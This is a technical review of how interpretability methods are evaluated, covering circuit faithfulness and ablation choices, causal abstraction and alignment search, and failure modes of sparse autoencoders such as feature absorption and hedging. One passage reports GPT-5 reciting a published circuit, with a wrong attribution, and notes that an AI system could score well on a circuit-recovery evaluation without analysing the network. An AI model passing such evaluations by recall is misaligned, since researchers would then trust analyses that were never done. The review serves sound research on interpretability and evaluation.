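| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, SAE latents | Heads |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, one edge, or a full path from input to output | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, the value on another prompt (resampling), or the value after adding noise | Average |
| Positions in the text | All of them, or only those the circuit doesn't specify | Only those not specified |
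| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on a corrupted prompt | Damage |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit, or everywhere else | Everywhere else |

Replacing a head's whole output affects every later component that reads it, while replacing an edge affects only one of them. Restoring the circuit during a corrupted run lets the restored signal leak through edges outside it, while ablating everything else during a normal run confines the signal to the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

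They then rescored the published indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole outputs gave a much higher score. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole outputs. Ablating at every position in the text also lowered the score. Depending on the combination of these choices, the score could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit assigns the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the most literal test of their claim ablates all other edges at those positions. The median score under that test was well over 100%.

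Smaller details mattered too. The score was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first than for those in which it comes second. It also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations. Even the order of the arithmetic made a difference. Take two prompts on which the model's logit differences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided:

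((2 + 2) / 2) / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 2 / 2.5 = 80%.

Dividing first and then averaging gives

(2/4 + 2/1) / 2 = (50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%.

The circuit appears to miss a fifth of the effect under one calculation and to overshoot it by a quarter under the other, but it does not come close to the model on either prompt. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

The pattern was similar for other circuits. For a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, although guessing would give 33%. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied evidence for a wrong answer, whereas averaged activations only remove information about the sport. Miller and colleagues add that this result doesn't refute the original study, which was trying to locate where the model recalls the fact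 and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

### Averages and worst cases

Miller and colleagues also conclude that the circuit for the indirect-object task is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. Across prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores would be expected if the model itself barely prefers either name, because the denominator is then close to zero. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the mean.

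Errors in logit-difference scores can cancel when averaged across prompts. A circuit that recovers 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest averages 100%, so a search that maximizes closeness to 100% scores it as highly as a circuit that is right on every prompt. KL divergence is safer here because it is never negative, so overshooting on one prompt can't offset undershooting on another. But the average divergence can still be low if the circuit fails badly on a few rare prompts.

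In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for such failures by finding the inputs on which a published circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The circuits for the indirect-object and docstring tasks both failed to match their models even on some ordinary inputs from those tasks. In the docstring task, a small model predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. A circuit is less likely to do well by accident on a worst-case evaluation than on an average, but the worst-case evaluation still compares outputs under a chosen ablation.

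### One edge, two correct circuits

The compiled X-Proportion model shows why the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. The model uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only for the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves the positions, so the model works as before and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the positions and the model fails, so under that ablation the edge does belong.

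Conmy and colleagues had run their searches with resampling but scored the results against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored against the edges needed under resampling instead, ACDC, subnetwork probing and a simpler method that ranks components by importance all recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. The search methods had seemed to fail because the search and the scoring used different ablations. Similarly, Edge Pruning's perfect recovery shows that it can find the right circuit when both use the same ablation.

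On GPT-2, Miller and colleagues mostly rescored circuits that other people had already found, which shows that the score is sensitive to the ablation. They say that researchers using a different method might have arrived at a different circuit, but they didn't rerun the original investigation to find out. Almost by definition, a search under one ablation returns the best circuit it can find for that ablation, but whether the same circuit would be best under another has to be checked.

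Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that most of the ablations are wrong. Zero ablation is appropriate if the indirect-object circuit should include the components that lead the model to predict a name at all, because it destroys that information. If the aim is only to explain how the model selects the right name, activations should be replaced with averages instead. The two circuits would then be correct answers to different questions, and it makes no sense to ask how well a circuit agrees with "the" mechanism until the question has been specified.

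This is convincing for X-Proportion, where one can say exactly what the disputed edge carries, but less so for some of the other effects. Nobody can name a question about GPT-2 that calls for averaging before dividing, or for computing average activations from a few sentences instead of many. A choice that changes the score without changing the question is a source of error that an optimizer can exploit.

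### Comparing circuits with random ones

Even with a fixed ablation, a faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the inputs, with anything from 40% to 60% acceptable.
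- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Share of inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
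|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion and Reverse (compiled) | Identical performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (2-layer model) | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (4-layer model) | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (GPT-2 small) | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for instance by completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" has appeared earlier. Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but their appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and shows that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges are significant.

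The equivalence test can fail a circuit that closely matches the model and pass one that doesn't. A circuit that recovers 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt fails because it never beats the model. The circuit in the averaging example, with logit differences of 2 and 2 against the model's 4 and 1, beats the model on one prompt and loses on the other, so it would pass if tested on many prompts like these. A circuit passes the independence test if the test finds no relationship, which is easier with little data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real one. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit did best, but it was also the only one they tested with zero ablation, because Conmy and colleagues had found it that way. Some of its advantage could come from the ablation.

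The minimality results are more useful in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the edges of the indirect-object circuit without losing faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit's score went up and down as they removed more edges, presumably because some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%, so all four are far from arbitrary, whatever their flaws. Removing any of the four also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But removing the indirect-object or Greater-Than circuit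 did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they resampled activations but not when they set them to zero, so they advise against judging a circuit by removal alone. They also warn that researchers could adjust the set-up until a favoured circuit passes.

### What has changed since

Later work has made scores easier to compare, but they still depend on the ablation. The MIB benchmark uses resampling for every method, so the winning method is the one that finds the best circuit under resampling. By restoring signals from the intact model, Geng and colleagues showed that the ablation can also decide which of two circuits scores higher on an ordinary language model.

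Comparison with published circuits has become even less reliable when a language model does the searching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including the roles of its heads and where several of them are in the network. GPT-5 presents these as the standard heads from published work and later tutorials, and it credits the original study to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An AI system that can recite a circuit in this way could score well on overlap with the published circuit without analysing the network.

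## 2023 to 2025: learned alignments can fit an algorithm to an untrained network

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour, but not the procedure they carry out. Wang and colleagues had to work out the procedure for the indirect-object circuit head by head. In causal abstraction, researchers instead start with a procedure, written as a short algorithm, and check whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables.

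### Testing an algorithm by swapping a variable

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher needs a map that specifies which activations hold S.

An interchange intervention replaces the value of S on one input with its value on another. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 1 + 2 = 3 and the total is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 4 + 5 = 9 and the total is 15. If the algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3) but takes S from the other input, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, the researcher records the activations that supposedly hold S during a run on (4, 5, 6) and copies them into a run on (1, 2, 3). The network matches the algorithm if it also outputs 12. If the activations held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they already held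 the total, it would be 15. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

This is more demanding than faithfulness, because the network has to produce a particular answer that is wrong for the input it received. But the result depends on the map, and a variable may not have its own neuron. Suppose two neurons hold a = S + 2z and b = 2S − z, and the network outputs (3a + b)/5, which equals S + z. Copying a alone gives 13.2, and copying b alone gives 7.8. However, a + 2b always equals 5S, and 2a − b always equals 5z, so swapping the value of a + 2b while leaving 2a − b unchanged gives exactly 12. A researcher who swaps only individual neurons will therefore miss that the network computes S.

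### The test becomes the objective

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns such combinations by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method's general form. An invertible function transforms the activations into a new vector, with a block of coordinates for each variable in the algorithm and a leftover block for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. In the original method, the function is linear and amounts to a rotation.

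Each training step takes two inputs and computes the answer the algorithm would give after a swap. It then swaps the corresponding block in the network, transforms the result back into ordinary activations, and lets the network finish its computation. The search adjusts the map to minimize

−Σ log p(algorithm's answer | input, swap),

where p is the probability that the network gives that answer. The researcher chooses the size of each block beforehand, although a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too, with a mask.

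Researchers test the map by its interchange intervention accuracy, and the search for the map maximizes a smoothed form of the same measure. They normally compute the accuracy on input pairs held out of the search, which guards against a map that scored well by chance on the search pairs, but not against one that exploits the swapping procedure itself.

In the original experiments, the researchers found perfect alignments on two tasks, one about whether items are equal and one about lexical entailment, which is whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But when they examined the entailment representation more closely, they could break it down into representations of the individual words. Because the two words determine whether one entails the other, swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation.

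### Steering through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found a way for the search to succeed at a place in the network that seems to play no part in the behaviour. They studied swaps along a single direction v of length 1. If A is the input that supplies the value and B the input that receives it, then

new activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) · v,

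where p_A and p_B measure how far each activation extends along v.

For the swap to change the output, the activations on A and B must differ along v, and the later parts of the network must respond to a change along v. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. A disconnected direction varies with the variable of interest but has no effect on the output. A dormant direction can affect the output, but the activation along it is the same for all normal inputs. Swapping along either one alone doesn't change the output. When v is their sum, the difference between A and B along the disconnected direction makes the swap change the activation along both directions, and the change along the dormant direction alters the output.

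Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this is easy to follow. It copies a number x to its output by way of three hidden units:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The unit h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5. Swapping from 5 into 1 along the sum of the h₁ and h₂ directions produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be after a successful swap, even though h₃ still holds 1.

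They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads information that includes whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search for the name-order signal in that MLP and also in the residual stream after layer 8, which every signal between the two groups passes through. A reduction of 100% in the table means that, on average, the model no longer scores the right name above the wrong one, and a larger reduction means that it scores the wrong one higher.

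| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

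If the MLP carried the signal, swapping everything in it should work at least roughly as well as swapping one direction. Instead, the full swap made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects.

An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They had already evaluated the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so testing on fresh data would not have exposed the problem.

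They also checked the residual-stream direction with evidence the search had not used. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also wrote to it, as the earlier account of the circuit would predict. The same search can therefore find a faithful or misleading direction, depending on where researchers run it.

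The misleading kind also appeared in factual recall. A swap along one direction could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain an earlier finding by other researchers that ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP, works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many middle layers of a larger GPT-2 model, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along a single direction with a large disconnected part.

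### What the dispute is about

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Some of them developed distributed alignment search, and Atticus Geiger had also helped write parts of the paper they were answering.

They interpret the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on Alpaca, a language model, interchange intervention accuracy was around 85% even on inputs unlike those used in the search. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the low figure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that removes almost half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely flips an answer alone. The factual-recall results are less open to the objection because the swaps did change the model's answers there.

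Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, they take the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that does not affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ looks illusory. But the swapping formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The rescaled test does not help Makelov and colleagues either, because their illusory direction now passes too. A single output depends on only one hidden direction, so both remainders point the same way, and the example is too small to show whether the test works.

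The reply's more general point is stronger. Activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a direction that describes how the network varies on real inputs will often have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. They note that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

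Both sides expect such directions to be common but disagree about how to describe them. One could say that the MLP holds two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because it would probably have to be true of every MLP between two communicating components. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) write that the disagreement is about the purpose of an explanation, since Wu and colleagues defend theirs partly by its ability to predict and control the output. That is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but for someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally transmits name order, the −8% for the whole MLP is strong evidence that it does so outside this MLP.

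### Any algorithm, any network

A rotation is a fairly restricted map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

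- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps to its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
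- The network solves the task.

The core of the proof is a kind of lookup table. A single real number can identify any member of a countable set, so a map can make each new coordinate identify the entire input by itself. In the adding network, when the coordinate assigned to S is swapped from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), it identifies (4, 5, 6) and the remaining coordinates identify (1, 2, 3), which is enough to determine that the output should be 12. This mixture never occurs in a normal run, so the map can translate it back into any unused setting of the activations that makes the network output 12. The same construction works for every other pair of inputs. Because the map encodes the correct outputs, the network itself may never compute x + y.

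Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training will find it or that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. The theorem's fifth assumption also excludes networks that can't do the task, so the claim about untrained networks is based on experiments.

The experiments compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map as in the original method, and a reversible neural network whose size could be varied. In one task, the network receives four short vectors and has to report whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. With a linear map, accuracy for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the equalities were mainly available earlier.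 With the neural-network map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map also achieved over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

The indirect-object experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the order of the names is ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. The neural-network map aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size, although only models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn it at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

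A map this flexible does not always succeed. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first vector and then does everything else in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their neural network was too small. More importantly, the learned map for the indirect-object task did poorly on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences, apparently because it had memorized facts about particular names. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on a flexible map, but it did not expose the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found with a linear search.

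### What would justify a linear map

The natural reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues say the theorem's problem does not arise if maps have to be linear, and they suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant variables linearly.

It is hard to know when that is so. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some neural networks encode information non-linearly, such as language models that arrange days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. A linear map may still work for such shapes. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate if the researcher allots the variable two dimensions. But if a variable requires a curved map, a linear search will miss it, and researchers can't tell from a low score whether the algorithm or the map was wrong. They also can't easily use causal abstraction to find out how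 a network encodes information if they have to assume the answer to get a meaningful score.

An argument over probes went through the same stages. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. Researchers proposed controls for memorization and ways to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled the argument.

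A comparison with an untrained network at least partly justifies using linear maps. In the large Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own performance and approached 100% only after full training, so its score contained information about what the model had learned, while the eight-layer map's score contained almost none. Sutter and colleagues say that this intuitively favors linear maps, but that they cannot make the argument formal. They also point out that the linear map sometimes outperformed the model it was meant to explain, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task too. Together with the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights, this means that a linear map can still add structure that the model lacks, though less than a nonlinear map can.

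### Thousands of perfect explanations

All these results depend on a learned map, so the problem might come from how the map is learned. Méloux and colleagues avoided this learning step by studying networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given kind.

The main example Méloux and colleagues use is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Méloux and colleagues listed 56 such formulas and tested two of them by hand. They found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. To exclude trivial variants, they counted a map only if no other perfect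 map assigned a meaning to a wider range of activations.

They also went in the other direction, from circuits to algorithms. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each one, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. Each subnetwork had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

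As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

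These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might hold two copies of a variable, and then both could be right. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so the tests are much easier to pass than they would be for a language task. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

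A search can miss the right explanation even when that explanation has the highest score. A better optimizer or more computing time would then help. Neither would fix the failure in the XOR results, where incompatible explanations all have perfect scores. Which one the search returns depends on something other than the score, such as the random starting point or the order in which the program tries the candidates. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is the extreme case, where every algorithm for the task ties at 100%. Either kind of failure could explain why Bhaskar and colleagues' repeated runs of Edge Pruning returned different circuits with almost equal scores.

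Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler, sparser explanations did not single out one of the tied explanations in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out.

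They also consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics have different starting points but make the same predictions for every experiment. Two explanations of an XOR network, however, have only been shown to match on the swaps and inputs in the test. If one places a gate in a neuron that the other leaves out, the two may well predict different results from removing that neuron.

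## 2023 to 2026: dictionaries that reconstruct well can miss the model's features

Causal abstraction requires researchers to propose an algorithm before they can test it. Much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that they require no such guess. A researcher trains the SAE on a model's activations and then looks at what each latent responds to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early SAEs on small transformers had latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that later work scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations from a few dictionary elements at a time, and the dictionary that does this best may not consist of the model's own features.

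### The objective and the hope behind it

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. These directions are called features. There are many more of them than dimensions, but only a few are active at a time, so an activation vector has the form

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where fⱼ is a feature's direction and aⱼ its strength, which is usually zero. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, with the dictionary's directions dⱼ in place of the fⱼ and the latent activations zⱼ in place of the aⱼ. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latent activations, in the hope that each dⱼ will end up pointing along one of the fⱼ. The objective doesn't contain the fⱼ, so this happens only if the model's own features are also the cheapest parts from which to build its activations.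 Older theorems on dictionary learning lend the idea some support. If few enough entries are active and their directions are different enough, there is only one sparse way to write a given vector.

The L1 penalty uses the sum of activations as a proxy for the number of active latents. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. Some newer designs limit the number directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU has a learned activation threshold for each latent.

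### One active latent instead of two

Suppose a model has a feature s for "starts with S" and a feature n for "snake", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "sun" activates s and the word "snake" activates both, so, ignoring any other features, the activation vector for "snake" is s + n. The correct dictionary has one latent for s and one for n. On "snake", both latents are active with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2.

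Suppose we now replace the second direction with the merged direction (s + n)/√2, which also has length 1. On "snake", the merged latent with activation √2 gives exactly s + n, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays off. The number of active latents falls from two to one, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. Nothing changes on "sun". The SAE's encoder can easily keep the "starts with S" latent off on "snake" by computing its activation as the dot product of the input with s − n, which is 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "snake".

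Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so they have the same explained variance and loss recovered. The wrong one has the lower training loss, however small λ is, even though its "starts with S" latent doesn't activate for snakes.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. In their proof, a number δ measures how much of the general feature the specific latent has absorbed, from 0 to 1. If p is the probability that both features are active and q the probability that only the general one is, the expected L1 cost is

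p(2 − δ) + q,

which falls steadily until absorption is complete. The merged direction in the proof is longer than 1, so the cost for "snake" goes all the way down to 1. Fixing the length of the directions, the usual protection against shrinking activations, reduces the reward for absorption but doesn't remove it.

They also trained small SAEs on artificial activations with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could be active only together with another, absorption appeared in the latents for those two features, and the other two latents were unaffected. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. If the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still lost about a third of its activation whenever both were present.

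### Absorption in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to find absorption in a real language model, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined its activations on the word being spelled. They trained a probe for each letter and compared these probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model.

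One latent in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent that responds to variants of "short" was active. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the first latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

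The researchers then ablated latents one at a time and measured the model's preference for the right letter. On "short", the "short" latent had a far larger effect than any other. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The SAE had therefore moved information that the model uses out of the latent that seems to represent it and into one that seems to represent something else.

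They counted a case as absorption if the probe recognized the letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They chose the cutoffs by looking at examples, so the exact rates don't mean much, but the criterion probably misses cases, such as those where the main latent is only weakened or several latents share the absorbed feature. They couldn't use it after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to a later position.

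An SAE is meant to present a model's information in units that can be read separately, and a dictionary can fail at this without losing any information. "Starts with S" is still in the dictionary, spread over a main latent and a number of exceptions, and somebody who knew all the exceptions could add them back up. But keeping the information is not enough to justify an SAE, because the raw activations already contain all of it. For someone who only wants to know which concepts a model represents, a dictionary with "red square" and "red circle" may be almost as good as one with "red", "square" and "circle". Someone who relied on a "deception" latent as a warning, however, would need to know about the exceptions, and would not be able to find them from the latent's own activations.

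### Too few latents

Wider SAEs have more absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs have the opposite problem, caused by the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Take an SAE with only one latent and a model with two features, a general one and a specific one that occurs only with it. Suppose the general feature is active alone on 30% of inputs and both are active on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the general feature, it makes no error on the first group and an error of 1 on the second, because the specific feature is missing. The average error is 0.10. If the latent tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific feature, the errors are about 0.08 and 0.45, and the average is

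0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.07.

Training settles on a mixture of features because being slightly wrong on every input gives a lower loss than being right on most and very wrong on a few. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example, because adding some of the specific feature never makes the latent active more often. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one. A full-width SAE correctly recovered features that were merely correlated.

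To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been carrying parts of missing features, those parts should move to the new latents. The old latents did change more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The effect shrank as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

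The Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. It requires the first few hundred latents to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first few thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. This reduces absorption because a general latent can't easily have exceptions if it must sometimes work without the specific latents that cover them. But the inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner groups less weight let the two errors partly cancel. In a toy model, this produced a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma, it improved sparse probing, in which a simple classifier identifies a concept from a handful of latents. It also improved targeted probe perturbation but not spurious correlation removal, although the two are meant to measure the same thing. Chanin's later audit found both of these tests unreliable,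 so the sparse probing result is the better evidence.

### Too few latents active at once

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They consider a design better if its error is lower at the same L0, and they treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that such plots can rank a wrong dictionary above the right one.

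They generated activations from 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. At 18 many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. They then built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. When eleven features are present but only five latents can be active, a latent can reduce the error by including a little of the features that usually occur with its own.

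A better optimizer would make this worse. In a smaller example with five features, the researchers started training at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved away from the correct dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small change to it will improve the score while making the dictionary less accurate. Raising L0 to the right value later in training only partly repaired the damage, while an SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered fully.

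Nobody knows the true L0 in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions as a rough guide, since latents that contain pieces of the same features will resemble one another. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200, and sparse probing also worked best at about that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may well be too sparse. But some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and the right L0 may differ from latent to latent, so the similarity is more useful for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one.

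Lowering L0 leaves fewer latents to look at for each word, which is meant to make a dictionary easier to read. But a latent for French poetry may then include a negative component for Harry Potter, just because the two rarely occur together.

### A test with 3,200 known features

In these examples, the SAE misses the true features because they form a hierarchy, the dictionary is too small, or the limit on active latents is too strict. Korznikov and colleagues removed all of these obstacles. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, each active independently of the others, with about 20 active at once. They then trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature's direction and that of the most similar latent.

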